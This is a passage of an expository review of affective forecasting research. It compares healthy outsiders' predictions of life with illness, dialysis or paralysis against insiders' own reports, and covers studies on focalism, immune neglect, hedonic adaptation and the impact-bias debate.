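# Affective forecasting errors in outsiders' judgments of illness, poverty and loss

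## What outsiders predict and what insiders report

Affective forecasting is the prediction of how a person will feel in a future or imagined situation. People who have never been seriously ill, disabled, poor or bereaved tend to expect those conditions to feel worse than the people living in them report. An early example is *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (Sackett and Torrance, 1978), in which a random sample of the public received written scenarios of life in various states of health. On a scale where 0 is dead and 1 is full health, healthy people rated quality of life on dialysis, which cleans the blood when the kidneys no longer can, at .39, while dialysis patients rated their own at .56. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites both figures and mentions similar gaps for other serious conditions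 and for some milder ones.

A difference of .17 is large when these scores are used to compare treatments. Health economists multiply years of life by scores on this scale to get quality-adjusted life years, and compare treatments by how many of these a budget will buy. A treatment that keeps a dialysis patient alive for ten more years yields 5.6 of them at the patients' figure and 3.9 at the healthy people's figure. A treatment that spares someone ten years of dialysis yields 4.4 at the patients' figure and 6.1 at the healthy people's. So a health service that adopts the healthy people's figure will put more into prevention and cure, and less into keeping dialysis patients alive. Most national guidelines take their valuations from the general public, for reasons of democratic legitimacy, according to *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* (2019).

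The gap is common but not universal. *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status* (De Wit, Busschbach and de Charro, 2000) collected 38 studies that compared patients' valuations with those of other people, such as doctors, relatives or students. Patients gave higher values in 22 studies and lower values in 2. Another 3 had contradictory results, and 11 found no difference, though some of their samples may have been too small to detect one. For some conditions, the error may run the other way. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) argues that people are likely to underestimate how bad chronic conditions are, especially mental illness, which is somewhat at odds with the dialysis figures.

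### Insiders, outsiders and their forecasts

An insider is a person now living in a condition, and an outsider is anyone who judges it without having lived in it. A nurse who has worked nights for ten years is an insider to night work, and a friend who has never worked nights but says she couldn't stand it is an outsider. Doctors and policymakers are outsiders to most of the conditions they make decisions about. So is an AI system that infers what people value from their words, ratings or choices.

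A person can also be an outsider to her own later life. Riis and colleagues give the case of someone with a bowel disorder who is considering a colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. She knows her character better than her surgeon does, but she has never lived with a colostomy. If she overestimates how miserable it would make her, she may refuse an operation that would have benefited her. A healthy person who writes an advance directive is in a similar position, because she is choosing treatment for a later illness that she has not yet experienced.

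Her guess about life after the operation is an affective forecast. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) gives another example, a would-be dog owner who pictures a companion fetching the newspaper and forgets the chewed shoes and the early walks in freezing rain. People are usually right about whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Sometimes they guess too low, as when shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. More often they overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings, a tendency called the impact bias. For example, a football supporter may expect to be upset for a week if his team loses a final, but feel better by the next morning.

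This is partly because he is thinking only about the match. A work deadline, a car repair and a visit from old friends will take up most of his attention that week. People tend to give too much weight to whatever feature of a life they are attending to when they judge it. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion, or focalism when the judgment is a forecast. An outsider asked about dialysis naturally thinks of the machine. Most of the patients Riis and colleagues describe need it for about three hours, three times a week, or about nine of the week's 168 hours, though the fatigue and strict diet also affect them outside those hours.

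Wilson and Gilbert's other main explanation is immune neglect, the failure to foresee how far people's own coping and reinterpretation will soften a bad event. They compare these defences to an immune system. After a break-up, for example, the former partner slowly comes to seem less suitable, and the pain eases. Hardly anyone forecasts this on the day of the break-up, because the reinterpretation happens largely outside awareness.

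Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances. A pay rise that was thrilling in March is just the salary by autumn. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, describe a widely used model of the process. Each person has an adaptation level A, the level of circumstances that feels neutral, and feeling depends on the distance between present circumstances X and that level. In the simplest version:

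u = X − A

Suppose a person's feeling equals her circumstances (X) minus the level she is used to (A), and that A moves a fixed fraction of the way towards X after each period. If the fraction is one half and an illness cuts her circumstances from her usual 10 to 4, she feels −6 at first, then −3, −1.5 and −0.75. An outsider who imagines the first day and assumes the feeling will last will predict −6 for every later period.

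In this form the model implies that every lasting misfortune eventually stops hurting, which is too strong. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant, u = c + (X − A), for the part of an experience that stays good or bad no matter how used to it people get. The size of c for a given condition has to be measured. Few studies have observed any adaptation to noise, for instance, and one found that first-year students were more annoyed by dormitory noise at the end of the year than at the start. Frederick and Loewenstein also find it hard to say what adapting to depression could mean, since depression is itself a way of feeling. That may be one reason mental illness does not fit the pattern of the dialysis figures.

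Kahneman and Sugden (2005) distinguish two senses of "utility". Experienced utility is how good or bad a condition feels while someone is living it. Decision utility is how much a person wants or avoids it, as shown by their choices and trade-offs. An hour in the dentist's chair may be only mildly unpleasant, so its experienced utility is slightly negative, but if the patient put off the appointment for six months, its decision utility was much lower. Kahneman and Sugden worry that people choose based on forecasts of how they will feel, so errors in those forecasts carry over into their stated preferences.

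### Whose error is it?

It is tempting to read .39 against .56 as a mistake by the healthy people. The figures do not support that by themselves. Let T be the true value of life on dialysis, and let i and o be the biases of insiders and outsiders, meaning whatever pushes each group's number away from T:

Insiders' report: T + i = .56

Outsiders' prediction: T + o = .39

Subtracting the second line from the first gives i − o = .17. The true value has dropped out. Any pair of biases that differ by .17 fits the data equally well:

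| Insiders' bias (i) | Outsiders' bias (o) | True value (T) | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −.17 | .56 | Outsiders only |
| +.17 | 0 | .39 | Insiders only |
| +.09 | −.08 | .47 | Both, in opposite directions |
| −.10 | −.27 | .66 | Both, too gloomy |
| +.27 | +.10 | .29 | Both, too cheerful |

Riis and colleagues describe the cause of the gap between outsiders' predictions and patients' reports as disputed, and they list plausible errors on each side. Healthy people may fail to foresee adaptation. They may also remember their own bad moments more readily than their good ones, and so underestimate everyone's mood, including patients'. Patients may exaggerate their well-being for the sake of those who look after them, or to avoid seeming like complainers. They may also overstate it unintentionally, because a few good moments can dominate their summary of a week while long stretches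 of mild unhappiness are mostly forgotten.

*Whom should we ask?* (2020), a systematic review of the debate over whether to use patients' or the public's valuations, found that each side criticizes the other's preferred group for similar faults. Defenders of the public's valuations, for example, argue that patients have adapted to their illness and that being far below full health distorts how they judge it.

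Some of the bias may come from how people interpret the rating scale rather than from their views of dialysis. *It must be awful for them* (2006) points out that respondents have to interpret the scale as well as judge the condition, and that people interpret scales differently. Frederick and Loewenstein observe that when people rate their happiness out of 100, one may take 100 to be the happiest she has ever been, another the happiest anyone could be on earth, and a third heavenly bliss. Illness might also change what a person means by a number, which is called scale recalibration, and equal ratings could then describe unequal lives. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* (2011), Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues go further and suspect that measurement methods, rather than errors of thought in either group, produce most of the observed differences.

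Research on dialysis offers some support for that suspicion. *Health Valuation of Dialysis with the EQ-5D* used data on Dutch patients who had recently developed kidney failure and found the reverse of the usual gap, with society's valuation generally higher than the patients' own. The societal figure came from a standard questionnaire about problems such as pain and mobility, with weights supplied by members of the public. The patients instead marked their health on a line running from the worst imaginable to the best. Because that line does not have death at the bottom, the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that these patients really thought worse of their lives than the public did, and the same doubt applies to gaps in the usual direction.

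A gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings does not always reflect inside knowledge. De Wit and colleagues asked dialysis patients and students to value a state that was hypothetical for both groups: being bedridden, unable to wash or dress, in extreme pain and extremely anxious. They asked how much remaining life each person would give up for normal health, and the answers implied a value of .50 for the patients and .20 for the students. The patients were on average 57 years old and the students 22, so age may account for some of this difference. A meta-analysis summarised in *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* found that patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical states overall, but that patients gave higher values when they rated their own state. This pooled result deserves more weight than one comparison with students. It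 suggests that the usual gap has something to do with living in the condition, whether that gives insiders knowledge or a new bias.

Every new report has its own bias, so it adds one unknown along with one equation. It helps only when there is independent reason to think that its bias is small, or that it equals a bias already present, so that the two cancel.

Riis and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by giving patients and healthy people handheld computers that prompted them at random moments to record their current mood, which leaves little room for faulty memory. Patients' recorded moods should be lower than their summaries of the week if they exaggerate in those summaries, and higher than healthy people's predictions if the healthy people mispredict. Studies that follow the same person from health into illness can subtract one rating from the other. This removes the effect of a lifelong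 habit of giving cheerful ratings, but not the effect of scale recalibration between the two measurements. Experiments on smaller events can compare a forecast with the same person's later report on the same scale, but they cover events such as football matches rather than kidney failure.

### The vindication argument

Suppose the evidence did come out against the outsiders. Many people would then draw a conclusion about authority, about whose valuation a doctor or a policymaker should follow. The reasoning, which may as well have the name "vindication argument", goes roughly like this:

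1. Outsiders predict that life in a condition is worse than insiders report it to be.
2. Errors in outsiders' forecasts, among them the focusing illusion, immune neglect and the failure to foresee hedonic adaptation, explain most of the difference.
3. Insiders make no errors of comparable size about their own condition.
4. Where two groups disagree, and error explains one group's judgment but not the other's, the other group's judgment deserves more trust.
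5. Therefore insiders are right about their condition, or at least nearer the truth than outsiders.

In the equation, o is about −.17 by premise 2 and i is about zero by premise 3. The problem is that "right about their condition" can mean several things.

The gap between outsiders' predictions and insiders' reports can mean that insiders are right about how the condition feels, which is a claim about experienced utility. On this reading, if a dialysis patient says she is in a reasonable mood most of the time, she is, and the outsider who imagined constant misery was mistaken.

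Or it can mean that insiders are right about how good their lives are. That is a larger claim, because a life may go well or badly in ways that never affect the person's mood. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, points out that people have preferences about things other than their own mental states. For example, a father wants his children to be safe after his death, but whether they will be doesn't affect how he feels today. To judge how good her life is, an insider may also have to compare it with lives she has not led. Someone blind from birth may have to compare her life with a sighted life, which she knows only as an outsider.

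The conclusion can also be about how much money or remaining life it makes sense to give up, or how much risk to accept, to avoid or escape the condition. Insiders' answers to that question need not match their moods. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, point out that people with kidney failure or paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, but often say they would make great sacrifices to recover what they have lost. Someone who wants to defer to insiders has to decide which of these reports to follow.

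## Experiments on how people mispredict their feelings

One premise of the vindication argument is that errors in outsiders' forecasts explain most of the gap between their predictions and insiders' reports. Psychologists have mostly studied those errors with small events, such as a lost football game, a disappointing exam grade, or a rejection for a job that paid $25. The forecast and the later report are usually close together in time, so a person has little time to change what she means by a 6 out of 9. This kind of scale recalibration is therefore much less of a worry than with kidney patients.

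### Californian weather and the focusing illusion

The best-known test of the focusing illusion was about where people live rather than an event. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life, from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied). Others rated the life of "a student with your values and interests" at one of the other three universities. Everyone also rated eleven aspects of life, such as job prospects, safety and winter weather, and said how important each one was.

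Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their own lives. Satisfaction averaged 2.79, and the regions differed by only 0.01 after adjustment for ethnic mix and other differences between the samples. But students in both places expected Californians to be happier, Midwesterners by 0.57 points and Californians by 0.64.

The students were right that Californians were happier with their weather, rating their own winters 4.03 points higher than Midwesterners rated theirs. But the students mistakenly expected this to make Californians more satisfied with life as a whole. Overall satisfaction depends more on things like work, money and friends.

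To test whether the weather was behind the mistaken forecasts, Schkade and Kahneman ran a mediation analysis. They measured how strongly the imagined student's region predicted his imagined life satisfaction, then how much of that link remained after they controlled for his imagined satisfaction with one aspect of life at a time. The F statistic for region, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance variation, fell from 26.6 to 2.1 when they controlled for climate and to 0.1 when they controlled for cultural opportunities. Neither result is distinguishable from no effect. The statistic fell only to 9.9 when they controlled for job prospects, and it rose to 40.8 when they controlled for personal safety. The predicted advantage was therefore associated with the differences that are easiest to see from a distance. But this kind of analysis can't show whether people's judgments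 of climate and culture came before their predictions of happiness, because a student who already had a favorable view of California might have rated all three more highly.

Schkade and Kahneman attribute the illusion to a difference in attention between the person who lives with a condition and the person who judges it. People think less about a condition once it is no longer new, and a paraplegic spends most of the day thinking about other things, such as food or gossip. The judge has been asked to imagine a paraplegic, so he thinks about the paralysis. He may also be imagining the sudden change of becoming paraplegic, when the question is what it is like to be one.

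In a small survey, 119 students estimated how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed that they were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32%. Those who had a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% bad and 53% good. This fits the idea that outsiders focus too much on the disability, since friends and relatives also see the ordinary parts of the day. But people who stay close to a disabled person may be more optimistic to begin with, so the survey can't show that knowing a paraplegic caused the difference.

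One result of the California study complicates its use as evidence that outsiders misjudge other people's lives. The students rated their own lives at 2.79 and the lives of similar students elsewhere at 1.99, and this gap of 0.80 is larger than the imagined advantage of living in California. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that it may reflect the familiar tendency to expect one's own life to go better than other people's. If so, some of the gap between an insider's rating of her own life and an outsider's rating of it may have nothing to do with her condition, since a Michigan student would also rate a similar student at Ohio State a bit low.

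Californians do enjoy their climate more, yet this makes no difference to their overall ratings. Schkade and Kahneman's explanation is that people don't think about the climate when they judge how happy they are. Outsiders may therefore give the climate too much weight, or insiders may give it too little. Insiders' judgments can be swayed by whatever they are attending to. In an experiment by Schwarz, Strack and their colleagues, which Schkade and Kahneman describe, students were asked how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation was .12 when the happiness question came first and .66 when the dating question did. A patient who has just filled in three pages about her symptoms may likewise judge her life differently from one who hasn't.

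### Football fans and focalism

In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) looked for the same error in people's forecasts of their own feelings. One or two months before a football game between the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, 88 fans predicted how happy they would be right after the game and on each of the next seven days if their team won and if it lost. Before making these predictions, about half filled in a "diary" for a day shortly after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as going to class, eating and seeing friends, and then wrote down what they would probably be doing each hour.

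The diary made no difference to forecasts for the day of the game. But for the three days after it, fans who had filled in the diary expected to be closer to their usual level of happiness than the other fans did. They also expected to think about the game less, which seemed to account for part of the difference in their forecasts. Filling in the diary had reminded them that they would have other things to do, though nobody had warned them that forecasts tend to be too extreme.

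Two years later, Wilson and colleagues asked 263 fans at the same universities about their happiness on the Mondays and Tuesdays after several football weekends. The fans were no happier after a win than after a loss. Some also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of the 283 thoughts were about Saturday's game.

The most direct test used only 27 fans, who forecast their happiness and later reported it. Fans without the diary predicted that on the day after a win they would be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale. When their team won, they were 0.14 below it. Fans with the diary predicted that they would be 0.08 above and were 0.54 below. The average error was therefore 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it. In a sample this small, the difference between these errors could easily be due to chance (p = .10). There is good evidence that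 listing other activities makes forecasts less extreme, and weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate.

Wilson and colleagues ran two further studies to find out why the diary makes people's forecasts more moderate. Participants forecast their feelings about imaginary national events, such as an accident that killed several astronauts. The diary might work because people expect other activities to distract them from the event, or because they expect pleasant activities, such as a good lunch, to offset some of the sadness. The results favoured the distraction explanation.

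### Six studies of immune neglect

Focalism should affect forecasts of both good and bad events, but immune neglect should affect only forecasts of bad ones, because people rationalize disappointments and have no reason to rationalize successes. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues reported three studies of events in people's lives and three laboratory experiments designed to separate immune neglect from the other errors (*Immune Neglect*, 1998).

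The first study compared different groups of students at the University of Texas. Those who had never been through a break-up predicted that two months after one, their happiness would be 3.89 on a seven-point scale. Students who had broken up with someone in the past two months rated theirs at 5.42, about the same as students who had never had a break-up (5.27). Single students predicted almost exactly how happy a new relationship would make them. One problem is that some students in the break-up group had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while the forecasters may have imagined being left.

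The second study avoided that problem by looking at tenure decisions, since hardly any assistant professor wants to be refused tenure, a permanent post. Gilbert and colleagues wrote to current and former assistant professors in the liberal arts college of the same university. The current ones predicted how happy they would be in each of the ten years after getting tenure or being turned down. The former ones, who had received their decisions within the previous ten years, reported how happy they were.

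| Happiness (1 to 7) | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| First five years after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| First five years after a refusal | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years six to ten after getting tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Years six to ten after a refusal | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The professors expected being refused tenure to hurt for several years longer than it seems to have. But the figure of 4.71 comes from only seven people, and only about a third of the current assistant professors replied. Those who would have minded a refusal most may also have worked hardest to avoid one, so the people turned down may have been more easygoing than assistant professors in general. The forecasts for years six to ten were fairly accurate. On this evidence, people overestimate how bad the first few years will be but expect to recover eventually.

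For the third study, the researchers questioned voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had rated their happiness at 5.00 before the result and expected it to be 4.07 a month after a defeat, but it was 5.33. They had also rated how good a governor George W. Bush would be, at 2.93 out of 7, and expected to think the same of him if he won. A month after his victory they gave him 3.60, although he hadn't yet taken office. They seem to have reinterpreted the outcome in a way they hadn't foreseen, which is consistent with immune neglect.

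Across the three studies, people overestimated their unhappiness after bad events much more than their happiness after good ones. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation, was around .4 for bad events and between .02 and .12 for good ones. This pattern is consistent with immune neglect, but also with the simpler idea that losing something feels like a bigger change than gaining it. Gilbert and colleagues therefore ran laboratory experiments in which they held the bad event constant and varied only how easily people could explain it away.

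In the first of these experiments, students were told that they had the dullest of three personality types. Some heard that a computer program had classified them, and others that two experienced clinicians had. Among students with a high opinion of themselves, those who heard it was the computer felt better five minutes later than those who heard it was the clinicians (5.31 versus 3.80 on a seven-point scale). Forecasters, who predicted how they would feel, did not expect this even when they had an equally high opinion of themselves. If anything, they expected to feel worse if the computer had classified them, though that difference could be due to chance. Two of the four groups in this comparison had only five students each.

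The next experiment used a made-up newspaper story about a baby who suffocated when his playpen collapsed. In one version, the babysitter had forgotten to lock the playpen and was watching soap operas. In the other, she had done everything right. Women who read only a summary expected the two versions to raise their fear and worry about equally, by 2.21 and 2.42 points on a nine-point scale. Among women who read the full story, fear and worry rose by 0.12 points when there was someone to blame and 1.34 when there was not. But the versions also differed in other ways. In the version with the careless babysitter, the baby was severely brain-damaged and had only two or three years to live, which may have made some readers less upset regardless of blame.

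The cleanest of the six studies was about a job rejection. Female students applied for a job that paid $25 for trying out products. To apply, they answered fifteen questions into a microphone. Half believed that one business student would decide whether to hire them, based on questions with little obvious relevance, such as why they had picked their major. The other half believed that three business students were listening, that the questions were relevant, and that they would lose the job only if all three independently judged them unfit. Every applicant then got a rejection letter. About half of all the applicants had predicted beforehand how they would feel right after a rejection and ten minutes later. The table gives these women's forecasts and actual feelings as changes from their happiness at the start, on a ten-point scale.

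| | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Right after rejection by one student | −2.10 | −0.40 |
| Right after rejection by three students | −2.11 | −0.68 |
| Ten minutes after rejection by one student | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| Ten minutes after rejection by three students | −2.00 | −1.26 |

Ten minutes after reading the rejection letter, the women whom a single student had turned down for the job were as happy as they had been at the start. They could tell themselves that he had asked silly questions and that someone else might have hired them. A unanimous panel was harder to fault, and the women it rejected still felt worse. But the women's forecasts were nearly the same in both cases, which suggests that they hadn't considered how much a good excuse would help.

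The rejection study isolates immune neglect better than the tenure study does. An assistant professor who overestimates the misery of being refused tenure might be forgetting about the rest of her life (focalism). She might be picturing the wrong event, such as unemployment, when most people find another post. Or she might be exaggerating on purpose to make herself work harder. Any of these would produce the numbers in the tenure table. In the laboratory, the women knew exactly what a rejection would involve, and almost nothing else happened in the ten minutes after it. A general habit of exaggerating disappointment should have inflated their forecasts equally whether a panel or a single student made the decision. But they overestimated how bad they would feel by 0.74 points when the panel decided and by 1.90 points when one student did. Immune neglect explains the extra 1.16 points, which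 the other errors can't account for.

In the overall analysis, the size of the forecasting error did not reliably depend on who had made the decision. Gilbert and colleagues rely on a narrower, preplanned comparison, which found that after ten minutes the women felt better about the single student's decision than about the panel's (p = .018). The women who had made no forecasts showed a similar difference, which supports this result. But in this experiment, the claim that forecasters overlook their own excuses is based on 39 people.

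Immune neglect also can't easily explain the top two rows. Just after reading the letter, before they had much time to rationalize the rejection, the women were already 1.4 to 1.7 points happier than they had predicted. Some of the error seems to have come from simply overestimating how much the rejection would hurt.

The women may have been more upset than they admitted, and similar doubts come up about patients who say they are content. Gilbert and colleagues think it unlikely that the women were hiding their feelings, because admitting that you predicted your own feelings wrongly is about as embarrassing as admitting that you are upset. It is also hard to see why the women would hide their feelings when one student made the decision but admit them when a panel did. Gilbert and colleagues think nobody can yet say whether people can sincerely believe they are happy and be wrong.

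### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

In most of these studies, researchers asked people to predict how happy they would be "in general" some time after an event, and later asked how happy they were. Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that this procedure makes people look worse at forecasting than they are.

Imagine a voter whose candidate has lost. Thinking about the result makes her feel 5 points worse than usual, and she thinks about it for a tenth of her waking hours. If it has no effect the rest of the time, it lowers her average mood by only half a point:

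effect on average mood = share of time spent thinking about it × effect while thinking about it

Suppose that before the election she had predicted a drop of 5 points. She may have mistakenly expected to think about the defeat all day, an error called focalism. Or she may have taken the question to mean "How will you feel about the defeat?" and answered it correctly. The researcher would record an error of 4.5 points in both cases.

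Levine and colleagues first tested this with 394 students who had a favourite in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, some students predicted how happy they would be in general a few days after Barack Obama won, if he did, and others predicted how happy they would be about his victory. The wording made almost no difference. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50, and John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

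A few days after Obama won, half of each group reported how happy they were in general. These students showed the usual impact bias. Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, and McCain's supporters were much happier. The other half reported how they felt about Obama's victory, and their forecasts were much more accurate. McCain's supporters felt about as bad as they had expected, and Obama's supporters felt slightly better than expected.

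Forecasts correlated .89 with later feelings when people were later asked how they felt about Obama's victory, and .30 when they were asked how they felt in general. Some of the .89 correlation probably comes from pooling Republicans and Democrats, since Republicans need little self-knowledge to predict that they will like an Obama victory less than Democrats will.

In a separate survey, Levine and colleagues asked students what they thought the general forecasting question meant. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% of those who had answered it said they took it to be about the election result, not their overall mood. Those students had predicted stronger feelings than the ones who read the question as the researchers intended.

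The exam study changed how people read the question and checked whether their forecasts improved. It followed 181 psychology students, 140 of whom got a lower grade than they expected. Some had answered the standard question, "in general, how happy will you feel?", right after imagining a lower grade than expected. Others had first predicted how they would feel about the grade itself and said whether it would affect their overall mood. Having already described their feelings about the grade, they were unlikely to think the general question was about the same thing.

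With the standard procedure, students who got a lower grade than expected had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 on a nine-point scale but later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94. With the extra questions, they had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63. Clearing up the question therefore removed about two-thirds of the bias. The same students rated their feelings about the grade at 4.04 on average, close to the 4.34 they had predicted.

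Individual predictions contained a lot of error that those averages don't show. The correlation between how students predicted they would feel about their grades and how they later felt was only .31. Levine and colleagues attribute this partly to the range of outcomes that counted as "lower than expected", which could mean a B-minus for one student and a fail for another. An accurate average is little help to an adviser who needs to know how one particular person will react.

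The football diary might also have worked partly by clarifying the question. Writing down what he will be doing at every hour of a Monday gives a fan a strong hint that "general level of happiness" means his happiness over the whole day. Wilson and colleagues didn't ask fans how they had understood the question, so their results don't show how much of the diary's effect came from this hint and how much from correcting focalism.

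Levine and colleagues then did a meta-analysis of 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. They measured overestimation with Hedges's g, the difference between predicted and actual feelings in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, g was 0.80. It was 0.16 for general feelings right after the event, 0.37 for feelings about the event after a delay, and −0.01 for feelings about the event right after it. The last three did not differ reliably from zero. On this reading, people were fairly accurate whenever the event was likely to be on their minds.

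Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that the meta-analysis had left out many studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified and miscoded others, and included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. Removing those conditions raised the figure for delayed questions about an event from 0.37 to 0.53. Recoding several studies raised the figure for immediate questions about an event from about zero to 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed ones. Each of these two groups had only seven studies, so a few coding decisions can change the figures a great deal.

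They also thought focalism could explain the new experiments. People who expect an event to have a strong effect on them may focus on it, and so read the question as about that event. The extra questions in the exam study might also have made students think about the rest of their lives, as the football diary did.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered both points with further analysis. Students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question. Students who got the extra questions expected to think about their grade as much as the others did, which would be surprising if the questions had turned their attention elsewhere. This is a good reply, though ratings of importance are only a rough measure of how strongly someone expects to be affected.

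Part of the dispute was about what counts as a delay. In the playpen experiment, women who read the full story answered two questions about it, including how well written it was, before they reported their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert said these women must still have been thinking about the baby. Levine and colleagues had classed the study as delayed because such questions can draw attention away from what is upsetting. To settle the question of delay, Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment with four groups of between 86 and 94 people. One group read a summary and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. The other three read the article and reported their feelings at different points.

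| | How bad people felt (nine-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Forecast from the summary | 4.92 |
| Right after reading the article | 4.33 |
| After two questions about its writing and interest | 3.41 |
| After a neutral two-minute video | 2.93 |

Two minutes of neutral video lowered reported distress by about a third from its level right after reading, which made a fairly accurate forecast look like a bad one. But even for people who answered immediately, the forecast was 0.59 points too high. Levine and colleagues report that this difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so it could be due to chance, but that doesn't show the forecasts were accurate. The difference is 0.29 standard deviations, a small overestimate in the usual direction.

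The rejection study is also hard to reconcile with Levine and colleagues' account. Their meta-analysis put it in the delayed group, but the women gave their first reports just after reading the letter and had still overestimated how bad they would feel. It seems safest to conclude that people often overestimate a little how bad they will feel right after a bad event, and overestimate its effect on their general mood a few days later by much more, partly because of how researchers ask about it.

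Both sides accept that people overestimate how much they will think about an event, fail to foresee how quickly they will adjust, and therefore overestimate its effect on their overall well-being. Both also distinguish the strength of a feeling from how often it comes and how long it lasts, as does the Happier Lives Institute, which defines separate biases for intensity and duration. The two sides disagree about whether people overestimate how strongly they will feel when an event is on their minds. Levine and colleagues think people mostly predict that strength correctly and are wrong mainly about how often the event will be on their minds.

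They also think those moments matter for decisions, even when rare. Parents who lost a child years ago may feel extreme distress only when they think about the death, and their mood on an ordinary day may be close to what it was before. Nobody would conclude from this that they should worry less about their other children's safety.

### From exam grades to lasting conditions

These experiments give independent reason to believe that outsiders' predictions are biased, which the dialysis figures alone could not do. Outsiders imagining kidney failure probably make some of the same mistakes. Researchers have also tested focalism and immune neglect on illness directly.

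Some of the gap over dialysis might also arise because outsiders and patients read the question differently. An outsider asked to rate life on dialysis may rate how he would feel about being on dialysis, while a patient rating her life may be thinking about her grandchildren. If so, .39 and .56 could both be reasonable answers to different questions.

The experiments can't show how large the error is for a lasting condition. Only about 1% of the thoughts that fans listed two or three days after a football game were about the game, so a forecaster who imagined thinking about it constantly was bound to be very wrong. Chronic pain can interrupt a person many times an hour. If someone is in pain for most of the day, an outsider who imagines nothing but the pain makes a much smaller mistake. Depression may affect nearly every moment. This could be one reason the Happier Lives Institute expects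 people to underestimate such conditions.

People's defences may also work less well against something that doesn't end. The rejected applicants had to explain away one letter, whereas a person with a progressive illness may come to terms with using a cane and then need a wheelchair. Gilbert and colleagues think that a setback has to hurt enough to set off these defences, and the Happier Lives Institute's list of forecasting biases includes the "region-beta paradox", the tendency for intense feelings to fade faster than mild ones. A mildly annoying bad back might therefore stay annoying for years, and a healthy person who expects to get used to it could be too optimistic.

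A study that lasts a week also cannot measure how much of a feeling is permanent, which is the constant c in the adaptation model. For most voters, c is probably close to zero after a lost election, but it may not be after paralysis. The tenure study covers the longest period of these studies, but it compared different people at different times, and only thirteen of them had been refused tenure more than five years earlier. A person who loses a job at one university can also remedy the loss by getting a job at another.

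Most of the participants were also students, and they had plenty to take their minds off a bad grade or a lost game. The football diary covered classes, meals and time with friends. A serious illness can end some of those activities, and poverty can make others too expensive, so people who are ill or poor may have less to distract them from their condition.

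## Comparisons of patients with healthy people who imagine being ill

In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared three groups: 29 people whom accidents had paralysed within the past year (11 paraplegic and 18 quadriplegic), 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, and a comparison group of 22 non-winners from the same areas as the winners. Everyone rated from 0 to 5 how happy they were at present, how happy they had been earlier (before the accident or the win, or six months ago for the comparison group) and how happy they expected to be in a couple of years. They used the same scale to rate how much they enjoyed everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

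| | Accident victims | Lottery winners | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness now | 2.96 | 4.00 | 3.82 |
| Happiness earlier | 4.41 | 3.77 | 3.32 |
| Happiness expected | 4.32 | 4.20 | 4.14 |
| Enjoyment of everyday things | 3.48 | 3.33 | 3.82 |

The accident victims in this study were 0.86 points less happy than the comparison group, which is about a sixth of the whole scale and more than chance would easily produce. The lottery winners did not differ reliably from the comparison group. Many accounts get these results wrong. The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability* says that both groups returned to their earlier level of happiness within a year. Walsh (2009), in *Predicting the Impact of Health States on Well-being*, cites the study among those that found little or no difference between people with and without a health condition.

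Brickman and colleagues themselves made the milder claim that the accident victims were still above the midpoint of the scale and not nearly as unhappy as one might have expected. But they didn't ask anyone to predict how happy accident victims would be, so the study has no forecasts to compare with the victims' ratings.

The study also can't show how much the accidents reduced the victims' happiness. The victims rated their earlier lives 1.45 points above their present ones, but they probably remembered their earlier lives as better than they were. They rated those lives 4.41, more than a point above the comparison group's rating of its recent past, and there is no obvious reason why people should be unusually happy before an accident. A year is also a short time to get used to paralysis. Schulz and Decker (1985), in *Long-term adjustment to physical disability*, questioned middle-aged and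 older people many years after their injuries and found that they scored only slightly below non-disabled people of similar age on three measures of well-being. Those with strong social support and a sense of control over their lives did best.

### A week with dialysis patients

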